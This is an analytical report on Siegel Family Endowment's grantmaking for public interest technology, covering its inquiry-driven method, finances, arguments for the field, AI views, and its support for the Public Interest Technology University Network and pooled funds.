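# Siegel Family Endowment and the Funding of Public Interest Technology

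## The endowment and the field it helped to fund

Siegel Family Endowment is a private foundation in New York that makes grants to understand and shape technology's effect on society. David M. Siegel, a computer scientist and co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, set it up in 2011. Part of its money goes to public interest technology (PIT), a term for both the design, use, study and regulation of technology for the public good and the field of people who do this work. In the mid-2010s, larger foundations, above all Ford, brought a lot of scattered work together under that name and paid for early fellowships and university programmes. The endowment funded the field alongside them.

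### What counts as public interest technology

Paola Villarreal, a self-taught programmer and data scientist from Mexico City, worked at the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on a Ford and Mozilla fellowship. Villarreal analysed public court records for lawyers contesting drug convictions, and in 2017 the state's highest court threw out more than 21,000 of them. Ford Foundation's *Justice by the numbers* (2022) calls this the largest single dismissal of wrongful convictions in US history. Villarreal, who puts the number above 22,000, told TecScience in 2025 that the court had cited the analysis in its ruling and found it convincing. This account comes from Villarreal and from Ford, which backed the fellowship, so it is hard to tell from outside how much the analysis influenced the judges.

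MyFriendBen is a free online tool from Code the Dream. North Carolina residents answer questions for about six minutes, in any of 16 languages, and learn which of 18 or more benefit programmes their household may qualify for. *The Siegel Times* (2025), Siegel Family Endowment's yearly review, puts the savings the tool identifies at about $2,500 a month, though what people receive depends on whether they apply and whether an agency approves them.

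Both cases involve more than a government using computers. Code the Dream is separate from the agency that pays the benefits, and Villarreal's analysis helped to undo what the state's own courts had done. Civic Tech DC's *What is Civic Tech* would classify a tax office's new payroll software as "gov tech", meaning tools for a government's internal systems, which it distinguishes from tools that people build with and for communities. A technologist on a government payroll can still do public interest technology, for instance by making a benefits form usable for the people who need it, because the test is whom the work serves. Nasser Eledroos, another technology fellow at the ACLU of Massachusetts, makes a similar distinction with business, saying that almost any corporate technologist has a duty to make profits for shareholders, while a public interest technologist has a duty to the public.

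Beyond that, the field's boundaries are unclear. The Ford Foundation counts designers, legal experts, artists, activists and members of affected communities as technologists, along with engineers. It also includes people who ask whether a given technology should exist at all. The think tank New America clearly excludes help desks and printer repair in its *Mapping the Public Interest Technology Landscape* (2017), but acknowledges there that almost nobody in the profession used the term "public interest technologist". *What is Public Interest Technology?*, from MIDAS at the University of Michigan, argues that the usual definitions cover only part of the field and should explicitly include equity.

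*Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (Knodel, Balakrishnan and Chambers, 2025) draws on interviews with leaders in civil society organisations and concludes that the field's breadth is both a defining feature and a persistent problem. It also cites a 2018 survey, *#MoreThanCode*, in which about 58 percent of practitioners did not consider themselves technologists, and some saw the phrase "public interest technology" as top-down and funder-driven. That complaint has some merit, because foundation money did much to spread the label.

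### How the field began

Foundations usually explained public interest technology by pointing to public interest law, which represents people and causes that the market for lawyers leaves out. Ford had spent heavily on public interest law in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *Here to There* (2018), a Freedman Consulting memo that draws on research for Ford, describes Ford's support. Ford paid for three studies that set out why public interest law firms should exist and how they might support themselves. It founded the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Native American Rights Fund. It also paid for clinics where law students worked on real cases, and in the 1980s it helped the American Bar Association make unpaid public service normal at large firms. There were about 92 public interest law centres at the time of the early studies and over 1,000 by 2000. Those two counts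 come from different researchers, and the growth is not all Ford's doing, because the civil rights movement had already helped prepare the way.

The memo describes three limits to the comparison. Lawyers are easy to identify because they need a degree and a licence, but no test or association determines who is a technologist. Lawyers also deal with government routinely, while a programmer can complete an education and a career without doing so. Finally, public interest law had nearly a hundred freestanding organisations before Ford's main investments, whereas technology had very few (the memo names one, Code for America). Freedman Consulting still thought that funders could learn from Ford's example. Its suggestions included careful planning, money from several kinds of source, and an active role in education like Ford's in law schools.

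The first large announcement came in February 2016. Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla, as the NetGain partnership, committed $18 million to public interest technology, according to Open Society Foundations' *Five Major Foundations Announce Groundbreaking Plans to Develop Public Interest Technologists*. The five had agreed jointly on only $1.25 million of this. They had given the other $17 million separately while they explored the field. In one such effort, Ford gave Mozilla $3.39 million in 2015 to create the fellowship that took Villarreal to the ACLU, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good*. Siegel was not among the five foundations.

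The aim in those years was mostly to get technologists into public interest work. NetGain wanted more of them improving government and civil society, and Ford supported reports on why so few ended up there. Joshua Elder, who heads grantmaking at Siegel, recalls the same emphasis in *Public Interest Technology in the Age of AI* (2026), Bridgespan's interview with the endowment's leaders. He says the goal was to bring technologists' expertise into government and nonprofits by getting them to work there. Elder thinks the field has since moved on to broader questions about how a whole society uses technology.

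In the same interview, Katy Knight, the endowment's president, says that a 2018 gathering convened by Darren Walker, then president of Ford, was a seminal moment. Before it, she says, many people in the industry sincerely believed that technology inherently served the public interest. Foundations then decided to organize and invest in a field, at about the time technology was losing its reputation as "the good guy". This is one participant's memory eight years later, and the NetGain grants were already two years old when the gathering took place. 2018 may be better described as the year when a wider circle of funders, including Knight, began to think of this as a common project.

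The next year Ford, the Hewlett Foundation and New America convened the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), with 21 colleges and universities as charter members, as announced in the Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push*. New America took on running the network. Siegel joined as a funder rather than a convener, as it did with the PIT Infrastructure Fund, a pool of money from several foundations.

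### The people and the three interest areas

Siegel has a doctorate in computer science and made his career in technology and finance. He co-founded Two Sigma, which invests by analysing large amounts of data. He chairs the endowment and also co-founded the Scratch Foundation, which supports a free coding platform for children. He brought his scientific habits to his giving. *A Tech-Focused Family Foundation Takes a Cerebral Approach to Education Funding* (Inside Philanthropy, 2022) quotes a 2020 interview in which he said "I'm a scientist at heart" and added that he wanted to find out what works and what doesn't.

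Before joining the foundation, Knight worked at nonprofits, Google and then Two Sigma, where she led corporate social responsibility and met Siegel as he was starting his foundation, she told NationSwell (2025). She joined the endowment in 2017 and began leading it in 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's *Katy Knight* profile. Elder is senior vice president and head of grantmaking.

The endowment divides its grants among three interest areas, each with a question that Siegel Family Endowment publishes on its website:

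- **Learning:** how to build schools and communities around the learner, with responsible use of digital technology.
- **Work:** how workers can shape the way AI and other new technologies change their jobs.
- **Infrastructure:** how communities can help to design and govern the systems they rely on.

The endowment defines infrastructure broadly. It holds that physical, social and digital systems depend on one another and that people should plan and fund them together, a view it calls multidimensional infrastructure. On this view, a school is a building, a digital network and a meeting place.

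Public interest technology runs across the endowment's three areas rather than forming a fourth, though Elder places support for technologists who build alternatives to the dominant technology under infrastructure. The endowment's work in the field is therefore harder to isolate than it would be at a foundation with a separate programme for it.

### How the endowment chooses and revises its grants

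The endowment calls its method inquiry-driven grantmaking and models it on the scientific method. The fullest account is the endowment's white paper *Better Questions, Better Insights* (2026), written mostly by its own staff.

The foundation's staff start with a broad question about a system, review what earlier grants and research have found, and then ask grantees, nonprofits and other foundations what is missing. From this they develop narrower questions for each portfolio. They care a good deal about the wording. Asking "How might we fix this?" assumes the foundation already knows what is wrong, so staff often prefer to start with "What is going on?"

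The endowment then forms a hypothesis. Its current one for the work area is that AI can do less harm and improve jobs if funders pay for research and trials in which workers have a say, and if the results reach employers, investors and policymakers.

The staff then look for grants that bear on the question. They ask an organisation what it is curious about and what it finds hard to get funded, and if the fit is good, a grantmaking manager writes the proposal with the grantee. The two agree on what they expect to learn and what would count as evidence, which may be interviews or case studies as well as numbers. One grant on the work question went to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which is supporting a national survey of how many American workers use generative AI, how often and for which tasks.

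During the grant, the endowment and the grantee meet twice a year to discuss a short written update. Managers ask every grantee in a sub-portfolio at least one common question so that they can compare the answers. Renewal depends on the quality of what the project has taught and whether that still matters to the question the grant addresses, rather than on the usual counts, such as the number of people served.

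Finally, the staff review what they have learned once a year and revise the strategy. They can also change a question in the middle of a grant. The white paper's main example is the Modern Classrooms Project, which trains teachers. Siegel first set out to help it scale up a programme for teacher leaders, which would ordinarily mean credentialing more of them. During the grant, both sides came to think that growth would last only if regional groups of these teachers supported it, so they changed the plan.

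That may well have been the right decision, but it shows how loosely the word "scientific" applies here. An experimenter who changed the outcome of interest halfway through would have trouble saying whether the original hypothesis had failed. The endowment's hypotheses are also so broad that it is hard to imagine a grant that would refute one, and the white paper describes no comparison groups. The method is closer to a disciplined way of taking notes and acting on them, which is still more than many grant reports amount to. The staff acknowledge that it takes time, does not suit every nonprofit, and yields few of the numbers that boards are used to seeing.

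The formal version of the method is also newer than the decade of practice the white paper describes. Siegel Family Endowment's *Introducing*, a short companion piece, describes people with no background in philanthropy who worked much as researchers do and only gradually noticed that they had a method. The endowment reports that the team responsible for this learning completed its first full cycle of inquiry in 2025.

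### Philanthropy as "society's risk capital"

Knight describes a foundation's role as "society's risk capital". In business, risk capital is money that investors put into young ventures knowing that they may lose it. Elder told Inside Philanthropy that philanthropy can take chances that others cannot, for example on a fledgling organisation or on a leader whom traditional funders have overlooked. In return, the endowment looks for an answer to one of its questions and some prospect that the work could later grow. A grant that misses its goal can therefore still be useful, provided somebody records and shares what happened.

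In practice the endowment is fairly careful about its risks. Elder said in 2022 that it might spend between a few months and a year getting to know an organisation before deciding, and acknowledged that applicants could find this "a bit frustrating". However, its staff did the writing, which saved small groups the work of an application. The endowment has also funded Khan Academy, MIT and Princeton, whose survival was not in doubt.

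### How much money there is

Siegel Family Endowment committed about $44 million in 2025, according to its own review of the year. For earlier years, ProPublica's *Siegel Family Endowment Inc* page gathers figures up to 2024 from Form 990-PF, the tax return that American private foundations file each year.

| Year | Total assets | Charitable disbursements |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $50.4 million | $0.1 million |
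| 2015 | $164.3 million | $5.0 million |
| 2019 | $369.1 million | $21.1 million |
| 2022 | $459.8 million | $29.4 million |
| 2023 | $500.2 million | $32.2 million |
| 2024 | $568.1 million | $33.1 million |

The foundation began with contributions of $5 million in 2011 and $43 million in 2012. Since then, most of its recorded income has come from investments. However, ProPublica has no extracted figures for 2016 to 2018, when assets grew a great deal, so the foundation may have received further large gifts in those years.

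The $44 million in commitments is not directly comparable with the 2024 disbursements, so it does not show an increase of a third. A foundation may pay out a commitment over several years, whereas disbursements are what it spent in one year and can include salaries and other costs of charitable work. Grants alone came to $27.8 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Siegel Family Endowment* page, which draws on the same tax return.

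Siegel is a mid-sized foundation by the standards of the field's founders. Ford reports an endowment of $16 billion, about 28 times Siegel's assets, and says it has committed over $100 million to public interest technology since 2016. Siegel's totals cover everything it funds, from computer science lessons to research on social media, without a separate figure for public interest technology.

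## The argument for technologists who serve the public

Knight and Laura Maher, the endowment's chief of staff, made the fullest case for funding the field in a 2022 essay written mainly for other foundations. It appeared in *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review series that Ford sponsored. Congress had recently committed more than $1 trillion to infrastructure, and Knight and Maher wanted "infrastructure" to also include technology and the people who build and oversee it.

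### From the premises to the grants

They start from the premise that technology benefits everyone only if somebody designs it to. They use "design" broadly, to cover everything from asking a community what it needs to maintaining a system and eventually retiring it.

The institutions that might insist on such design often lack the knowledge to do so. Legislators with too little technical help write poor rules, and Knight and Maher worry about the effect on the companies that must follow them as well as on the public. The public trusts civil society organisations more, but many of them cannot tell where a new product will create an opportunity or erode a right. Technology companies have the expertise, but they answer to shareholders, so they tend to put profit ahead of civic aims when the two conflict.

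Knight and Maher conclude that philanthropy should pay for people, governance and options. Funding people means paying for the fellowships, networks and university programmes that train technologists and place them where they are scarce. Governance includes both better rules for technology and better technology for government. Knight and Maher praise TechCongress for serving the first aim by placing technologists in congressional offices. As an example of the need for the second, each congressional office picks its own supplier, so the offices cannot easily combine their data. Options are alternatives to commercial platforms, and New_ Public is developing some of them. Knight and Maher compare these alternatives to public parks in an internet full of shopping malls, and insist that they must be good products, because people will not use a worse one out of conscience.

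The premises support paying for technical expertise on the public's side, but they do not fully establish a special role for foundations, because a government could get that expertise through ordinary hiring. That role depends on the further claim that investors avoid slow work with uncertain returns, and that somebody has to show it can succeed before others will pay for it. This is plausible, but Knight and Maher mostly assert it.

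### How multidimensional infrastructure supports the argument

The essay takes its framework from *Infrastructure* (2020), a white paper by Siegel Family Endowment that defines three kinds of infrastructure. Physical infrastructure is the built world of roads, power grids and parks. Digital infrastructure is data, software and the cables and towers that carry them. Social infrastructure is the organisations and public places through which people connect. The endowment compares the three to the legs of a stool, and asks anyone who changes one to consider the other two "in equal measure". The paper's cautionary example is Poughkeepsie, New York, where a new highway moved cars efficiently but cut the city in half and emptied its centre.

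Knight and Maher put people under the physical dimension, governance under the social and options under the digital. The match is awkward because fellowships are not part of the built world, and by the white paper's definitions they would fit better under social infrastructure. The framework is more useful for showing why the three kinds of funding depend on one another.

Knight and Maher mention translating websites that families use to claim the Child Tax Credit. Translation is digital work, but a parent also needs a device and a connection, and according to the white paper, 162 million people in the United States did not have high-speed internet at home. Some of them will use a computer in a public library. Parents must also trust the site enough to type in a child's details, and a local group may persuade them.

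Such a site needs a technologist who notices that the translated form fails on a cheap phone, and officials who can simplify the eligibility rules and who answer for wrongful refusals. It also needs software that the agency can inspect, change or replace. The agency will get little benefit from a good engineer if the supplier's contract keeps the code closed, or from open code if nobody there can read it.

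Michigan replaced much of its insurance fraud department with an algorithm that had a 97 percent false positive rate, and falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. The supplier maintained that the model was working exactly as intended, according to *Co-Powering an Emergent Horizon*, another essay in the Ford series in Stanford Social Innovation Review. *Public Interest* (Washington and Cheung, 2024), an essay for the research institute Data & Society, puts the state's net gain from the system at over $60 million.

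### Technopragmatism

The endowment calls its outlook technopragmatism. Knight described it in ImpactAlpha's *Optimist?* in 2024, in response to venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which promises that technology can solve any real-world problem. Knight would start with a particular community's needs, which may call for new technology, a new use of something that already exists, or no technology. Elder put it as "problems first and technology second" in the endowment's 2025 review.

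For example, Leanlab Education, one of the endowment's grantees, runs a network of schools that help companies design their products. One company, LitLab, had planned a tool that would generate practice texts for children learning to read. Teachers in the network said they also needed to know how well the children were doing, so LitLab added feedback. The teachers' need changed the tool, but LitLab was always going to build a product.

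The same is true of Knight's own examples. She names groups that build software with farmworkers, design data licences or support local technology businesses, but no community that looked at its problem and decided against technology. A foundation focused on technology will naturally meet more groups that choose to use it. Still, the "no technology" answer most clearly separates technopragmatism from a politer form of optimism, and an example of a grant that led to that answer would help.

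### AI as part of the field

When generative AI became widely known, people asked Knight whether it needed a new field called public interest AI. She told Bridgespan in August 2026 that her immediate reaction was "Absolutely not". She argues that AI is a technology and that a field for technology in the public interest already exists, so she opposes starting it again under another name. But she welcomes individual "public interest AI projects", such as Alpha Chat, an early chatbot that the organisation Current AI assembled entirely from open-source components. She also complains that foundations treat AI as a temporary initiative or a separate portfolio instead of letting it change how they work.

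Knight then distinguishes questions for public interest technology, which concern technical infrastructure, technical expertise or how a system functions, from larger questions about society. The latter are "public good questions", even when AI has made them urgent. Whether a benefits chatbot misunderstands Spanish would be a technical question, but it is for everyone to decide whether a state should let software refuse a claim, and engineers have no special authority over that decision.

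The distinction is a useful check on technologists, but it is hard to reconcile with the endowment's framework. Eryk Salvaggio, a consultant who wrote Siegel Family Endowment's *AI as Multidimensional Infrastructure*, describes AI as the joint product of people, machines, sensors, code and data. In his example, a city puts surveillance cameras where police already respond most often. The cameras lead to more police calls there, and the new data seem to confirm that the cameras are in the right place. To see the fault, an engineer has to understand the policing, and a city council has to understand the data. Knight's distinction may be more useful for showing who else should take part in a decision than for sorting decisions into two categories.

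Elder wants to bring in more of those people. He told Bridgespan that understanding AI now includes judging whether it suits a problem. He sees too many people forcing AI products into places where they do not serve the public. On this view, the field also has to help people outside the profession question what someone is selling them.

Knight thinks other funders should work out what AI is before they write a strategy for it. A handful of companies that make large language models increasingly define the term, and she does not want foundations to adopt their definition by default. Elder wants funders, Siegel included, to become more technical and to build and experiment themselves.

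The endowment has put a good deal of money behind this. Its grants for the first half of 2026, listed alongside a letter from Elder, total $35.1 million (Siegel Family Endowment, 2026). Open Athena, which brings engineers and computing power into university laboratories to build open AI models for science, received $10 million of that. Siegel is also one of ten foundations in Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year initiative to give people a say in AI's future (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025).

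### Whether anyone can measure success

A funder trying to build a field should be able to tell whether it has succeeded, but public interest technology is so broad that this is difficult. Siegel Family Endowment's *Introducing our Public Interest Technology Case Studies* describes the field as offering "a lens", and it is not obvious how to measure success in those terms. Sarah Drinkwater of Omidyar Network, another funder, told Research Live (2021) that technologists, academics and activists use different words for the same things. At a 2023 roundtable that Knodel and colleagues held, practitioners named the lack of success metrics as a major obstacle to their careers.

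But public health is also broad, and people who work in it count specific things, such as deaths from a disease. A benefits agency could likewise measure how many eligible families receive their money, how long applications take and how often the agency wrongly refuses them. Some participants at the roundtable thought the breadth of "public interest" was a strength, because it leaves room for different kinds of work. Elder also recommends the PIT Competencies Project, a framework of the values, knowledge, skills and behaviours that the field requires, which could at least give universities a common set of things to assess.

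This answers the objection for projects, but only partly for field building. Even if many good websites were built, that would not show that the shared label, networks and conferences had helped to produce them. A more practical measure might be how many people hold steady jobs doing this work after ten or fifteen years.

### Whether training leads to jobs

Knodel and colleagues judge that philanthropy has put most of its effort since 2016 into a talent pipeline. Yet one of the senior technologists they interviewed said the field still had no good model for people who want to make a career of it: "What do you study? Where do you go after?" Nonprofits with little money hesitate to hire technologists and struggle to match private-sector salaries.

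The problem may be worse than those interviews suggest. Knodel and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke to nobody who had failed to get into the field or had left it. They did the research for the Center for Democracy and Technology, which Siegel funds, so they are not hostile critics.

In the field's defence, supplying technologists can create some demand for them. An organisation that has never employed a technologist may not know what to ask of one, and a foundation-funded fellow lets it find out cheaply. Public interest law developed partly in this way, through law school clinics and new nonprofits. However, Washington and Cheung's history of public interest law also includes a federal grant programme for legal aid, which Congress created in 1974, and court-appointed lawyers for people who cannot pay. Government money and court appointments gave those lawyers regular work.

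Knight and Maher propose no equivalent for technologists. Their programme seems to depend on public employers eventually taking over the salaries, and the later careers of PIT-UN's graduates are one way to check whether that is happening.

### Who decides what the public interest is

Washington and Cheung are more worried about who gets to speak for the public. Their main example is Central Park, which wealthy New Yorkers planned on everyone's behalf. To make room for it, the planners seized land from Seneca Village, a community of free Black landowners. At the time, New York required Black voters to own at least $250 of property, and 10 of the city's 100 eligible Black voters lived in Seneca Village, so the seizure took away people's right to vote as well as their homes.

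Technology can do something similar. Bengaluru, India, won wide praise in 2006 for putting land records online, but doing so made it easier for people with technical skills to steal land from those without them. Washington and Cheung want the public interest to move from a "plutocratic model" to a democratic one.

The political philosopher Rob Reich makes a wider case against foundations. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* quotes him as writing, "Foundations are plutocratic. We should not pretend otherwise." Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Whither Big Philanthropy* summarises his view that private foundations let the wealthy hold power over society in perpetuity. Reich co-directed the Stanford centre that publishes the journal in which Knight and Maher's essay appeared.

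Siegel's idea of the public interest is open to dispute. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles foundations, calls economic inequity, one of the concerns behind the endowment's giving, a "far-left concept". Arata, an interviewee, told T4SJ, the project behind *#MoreThanCode*, that "public interest" suggests policy, power and privilege rather than work with frontline communities.

Reich also offers the strongest defence of foundations. Because they answer to neither voters nor customers, they can pay for long, risky experiments that might later serve a democracy. He calls this "discovery", according to Stanford PACS's *Just Giving*, and Knight makes much the same claim with the phrase "society's risk capital". The defence holds only if the public can examine the results and reject them.

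Siegel also says that communities should help design what it funds. Washington and Cheung would probably agree with the principle. They cite disability activists who installed a ramp on a Berkeley street corner in the 1970s without a permit. The activists' idea now helps anyone with a pushchair or a suitcase. But those activists chose their own cause, while the endowment's staff still decide which communities and questions to fund.

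### Expertise without power

Knowing what is wrong with a system does not give anyone the power to change it. Salvaggio describes an algorithm from MIT that redesigned Boston's school bus routes in under 30 minutes. The plan would have shared the better school start times more fairly, removed 120 buses and saved nearly $5 million. Wealthier parents and representatives of poorer neighbourhoods objected, and the plan was abandoned. Salvaggio blames its designers for skipping the political work of winning support. Arguably, the public also did what Reich's defence requires by rejecting an experiment.

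Washington and Cheung compare social media to Zuccotti Park, a privately owned public space in New York. During the Occupy Wall Street protests, the park's owner banned tents and sleeping bags, then used the new rules to evict the protesters. On social media, too, people talk in public on terms that a company can change. More technologists in Congress would not change who owns the platforms.

John Irons, the endowment's head of research, partly concedes the point, calling understanding "a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for positive change". Knight and Maher can reply that this is why they ask for governance and options as well as people. The endowment likewise goes beyond diagnosing harms. In *Infrastructure*, the current statement of its grantmaking in that area, it promises to pilot and test other ways of designing and governing AI.

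In *Why impact investing needs to prioritize public interest technology*, Negrón and Resner call it "untenable" to expect civil society to protect the public with limited funds while venture capital puts billions into new technology. By the endowment's figures, AI start-ups received $192.7 billion in venture capital in 2025. Humanity AI's $500 million works out to $100 million a year, or roughly $1 for every $1,900 of that venture capital.

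Foundations cannot outspend those investors, so the alternatives they fund will matter mostly where a government adopts them or writes a rule that companies must follow. Workers can also pressure employers directly. Siegel supports the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest federation of American unions, though Knight and Maher's essay does not mention unions.

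## The university network and the funds shared with other foundations

Siegel Family Endowment does much of its field building by paying into funds that larger foundations started. One supports projects at the universities and colleges in the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN). Another, the PIT Infrastructure Fund, supports organisations elsewhere in the field. The New Venture Fund, a Washington charity, holds the money for both.

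### How the money reaches a campus

Ford, Hewlett and New America convened PIT-UN in 2019, but a larger group of funders paid for the Network Challenge, the grant competition for its members. New America's *$3.1 Million Awarded to Grow Field of Public Interest Technology* (2019) lists seven: Ford, Hewlett, the Mastercard Impact Fund, Siegel, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures and the Raikes Foundation. All seven were still contributing a year later, according to New America's *Public Interest Technology Gets a Boost as Major Foundations Invest* (2020).

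The funders give their money to the New Venture Fund, a fiscal sponsor, which receives and administers money for projects that are not legal entities themselves. The fund had over 170 such projects in 2024 and made nearly $600 million in grants in 2023, according to its *Report Highlights Global Philanthropic Impact Across Education, Climate Action, Health Equity* (2024).

PIT-UN then calls for proposals, and its members compete for grants. In the 2024 round, universities could request up to $90,000 or, in a higher band, up to $145,000, according to PIT-UN's application form. The form set overheads at 20 percent of direct costs, so a $145,000 award left about $121,000 for the project.

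The first winners planned different uses for the money. MIT set up a cybersecurity clinic, where students would take an eight-hour online course, pass a test and help city agencies document how exposed they were to attack. Princeton proposed summer internships for computer science students at consumer protection agencies. The City University of New York offered small grants to lecturers who would write course materials and share them freely, and the University of Michigan proposed to survey practitioners of colour about what had held back their careers.

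### How much of it is Siegel's

Siegel's own contribution is hard to determine. ProPublica's summaries of the endowment's tax returns give yearly totals rather than individual grants, so the best evidence is the endowment's own published lists of gifts. Knight (2021), *Reflections on 2021 from Katy Knight, Executive Director*, lists $1.6 million for the New Venture Fund, a single sum that covers PIT-UN, the PIT Infrastructure Fund and Giving Compass, a separate project for donors.

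The later lists do not name the projects. Siegel Family Endowment's *Hope in the Details* (2022) records $1 million and $500,000 for the New Venture Fund, and the endowment's *Pursuing Progress Through Inquiry, Innovation, and Intentionality* (2023) records $1 million and $750,000. Neither list shows whether the larger sum was for one fund and the smaller for the other.

Siegel's gifts to the New Venture Fund from 2021 to 2023 total $4.85 million, about 6 percent of all its giving in those years. InfluenceWatch puts the gifts for 2020 to 2022 at $5 million, which would mean about $1.9 million in 2020. On those figures, Siegel put at most $6.75 million into the two funds from 2020 to 2023, and probably somewhat less.

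Ford approved about $14.5 million for the same two funds in those four years. Most of its support for the Network Challenge came from one grant of $4 million in August 2020, increased by $250,000 in 2022 (Ford Foundation's *New Venture Fund*). Ford gave a further $700,960 in 2021. Hewlett made three $1 million grants to PIT-UN, in April 2019 (Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund*), October 2021 (Hewlett Foundation) and October 2022 (Hewlett Foundation). Siegel was a substantial partner, but Ford gave at least twice as much.

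### More members, less money

PIT-UN tripled in size in its first five years. The money for the Network Challenge did not keep up.

| Year | Members | Network Challenge grants | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21 | 27 | $3.1 million |
| 2020 | 36 | 25 | nearly $4 million |
| 2021 | 43 | no figure | no figure |
| 2022 | 48 | no figure | no figure |
| 2023 | 63 | 18 | $2.3 million |
| 2024 | over 60 | 13 | just over $1.3 million |

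The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from New America, those for grants in 2023 and 2024 from PIT-UN's funding page, and the membership counts for 2021 and 2022 from Hewlett. Siegel Family Endowment's case study *Public Interest Technology University Network* (2023) puts the total by autumn 2023 at more than $15 million for over 145 projects. The two gaps matter because the rounds in the table account for less than two-thirds of that total.

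Sources differ on the 2024 total. In October 2024, Case Western Reserve University's *Francisca García-Cobián Richter named 2024 Public Interest Technology University Network Challenge Grantee* (2024) reported just under $1 million for 10 projects, the same figures New America gave. PIT-UN's own page has the higher figures, possibly because the network added three awards after the first announcement.

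There was little competition in 2019, when all 21 members won funding. In 2023 there were 18 grants for 63 members. Divided evenly among members, the money would have come to about $148,000 each in 2019 and $37,000 each in 2023. Universities that joined late gained a network of colleagues, but they had a much lower chance of winning a grant than the founders had in 2019.

PIT-UN stopped admitting members in 2023 and said it would not resume until 2025. According to Siegel's case study, it first wanted to address existing members' demand for partnerships by region and subject.

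### Regional hubs and "PITathons"

By July 2024 PIT-UN was organising itself around four regional hubs. Siegel Family Endowment later announced a round of awards worth over $16.3 million, including a grant for career fairs and for fellowships at these hubs.

In June 2026 PIT-UN drew up a call for a new kind of project, the PITathon, which it describes in *The Future PIT Workforce* (2026). PIT-UN had already funded student hackathons, where teams build a piece of software quickly, often over a weekend, under the name Tech for Change. In a PITathon, the people who live with a problem have to help define it, approve the wording and stay involved while the students work. Every track needs a named community organisation as a partner, and the host has to pay community partners for their time.

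PIT-UN also tells applicants not to assume that technology is the answer. It will not fund a technical solution to a mainly political problem unless the applicant has addressed that difference. This rule is close to the "problems first" outlook that Siegel's leaders describe, and it is more specific than most of what they have published on the subject, because applicants can lose funding by ignoring it.

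The grants are between $15,000 and $18,000, roughly an eighth of the largest award in 2024. A university that receives one has to meet with PIT-UN every month, submit a survey within ten days of the event, and file mid-grant and final reports. The call is 41 pages long. Some of these requirements protect the communities involved, which may well have seen universities start projects and leave before, but a small college with no grants office could reasonably decide that the grant isn't worth the work.

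Hackathon prototypes are often abandoned after the event, and PIT-UN asks applicants how they will avoid a "hackathon graveyard." Winning teams can apply to a follow-up lab in summer 2027. But the grants run from 1 December 2026 to September 2027, and grantees must return unspent money. A benefits office or tenants' group that wants to keep using a student project in 2028 will need other funding to maintain it.

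PIT-UN held its yearly gathering in Boston in 2023 and in San José in 2024. It announced in *The Public Interest Technology University Network* that the 2026 summit would be in Los Angeles on 14 October, during the city's technology week.

### What students and universities have gained

Andreen Soley, who was PIT-UN's director when Siegel wrote its case study, said that academics "were already doing the work" before the network existed. They lacked help from university leaders. A course taught jointly by computer science and law has to appear in both departments' listings. If the university credits all the enrolments to one department, the other has a reason not to take part. A young lecturer may also avoid such projects if they don't count towards tenure. PIT-UN therefore sought the support of presidents and provosts, who can change those rules.

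This is a sensible theory of how a field takes hold in a university, but it makes the network's results harder to judge. If the work was already going on, some of the courses that PIT-UN can now point to would have existed without it. Siegel's case study lists the signs of success that the network's leaders look for, and the first is that universities offer degrees, courses and certificates in the field "even if they don't always use that terminology". That standard is generous to the network, because a course on computing and ethics that began in 2015, before the network existed, could count.

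The leaders also hope that students will call themselves public interest technologists and look for matching careers, and that universities will form partnerships without PIT-UN arranging them. Both would be better evidence than the numbers of members and grants that the case study mostly reports, and a survey could measure either. The case study comes from a funder and relies heavily on the director of the organisation it describes.

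The most concrete figures on careers come from the network's first careers month, in October 2023. Six universities ran events that reached nearly 1,400 students and over 150 employers, according to New America's *The Public Interest Technology University Network*. The attendance figures show that employers were willing to take part, which matters given the doubts about demand, but they don't show how many students went on to work in public interest technology.

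A student who started a four-year degree when PIT-UN began would have graduated in 2023, so even a careful study could only describe the first few years of graduates' careers. Such a study would not be very hard to design. Where a clinic or internship has more applicants than places, the university could check whether the students it admitted are more often doing public interest work five years later than those who narrowly missed out. Without such a comparison, it is difficult to tell whether the programmes produce public interest technologists or attract people who would have become them anyway.

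Elder told Bridgespan that universities in the network worked together at first because the grants required it. "That worked," he said. "But it wasn't sustainable." He proposes making collaboration part of how universities normally operate, so that it continues after a grant ends, but he adds that funding still matters.

Elder doesn't explain how a foundation would bring this about, and relying on "culture" can amount to hoping that someone else will pay. Soley's account suggests a more practical version, in which universities adopt changes such as shared course listings or tenure rules. These cost little to keep once adopted, whereas a joint project needs new money every year. If PIT-UN's grants went to members that had agreed to such changes, the effects might last longer. Now that the Network Challenge has shrunk, many members have projects whose grants have run out. Counting how many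 still work with their old partners would be a rough but useful test of whether Elder's worry is justified.

### The PIT Infrastructure Fund

The PIT Infrastructure Fund began in 2020 and is meant for organisations that support the field as a whole, rather than for universities specifically. Siegel Family Endowment's *Allied Work* lists Siegel, Ford, Pivotal Ventures, Schmidt Futures and the McGovern foundation together as "current and previous" members, so it does not show which of them still contribute. Siegel's *Interest Area* page also describes the fund as a place where foundations can share expertise and try out investment strategies.

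Ford's published grants give some idea of the fund's size. Ford gave $2 million in August 2020, partly to design a way of governing the fund, and $3 million for the same purpose a year later. It gave another $3 million in May 2022, this time for continued joint grantmaking. It then gave smaller sums of $1.5 million in September 2023, $2.1 million in April 2024 (Ford Foundation) and $1.5 million in October 2024 (Ford Foundation). The six grants total $13.1 million, and the last ended in March 2026.

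The fund's sources of money are easier to trace than its spending. InfluenceWatch links it to a fellowship for students who want to use technical expertise in policy advocacy, and to a National Academy of Sciences committee on emerging technology in health and medicine. These two recipients don't fully account for where the money went.

A fund inside a fiscal sponsor has no tax return of its own, because the sponsor files one return for all its projects. Hewlett's grants to the New Venture Fund, for example, include money for a tax campaign and for a project on reproductive rights. When a donor lists only "New Venture Fund", as Siegel does for 2022 and 2023, readers can't tell which project the money supported.

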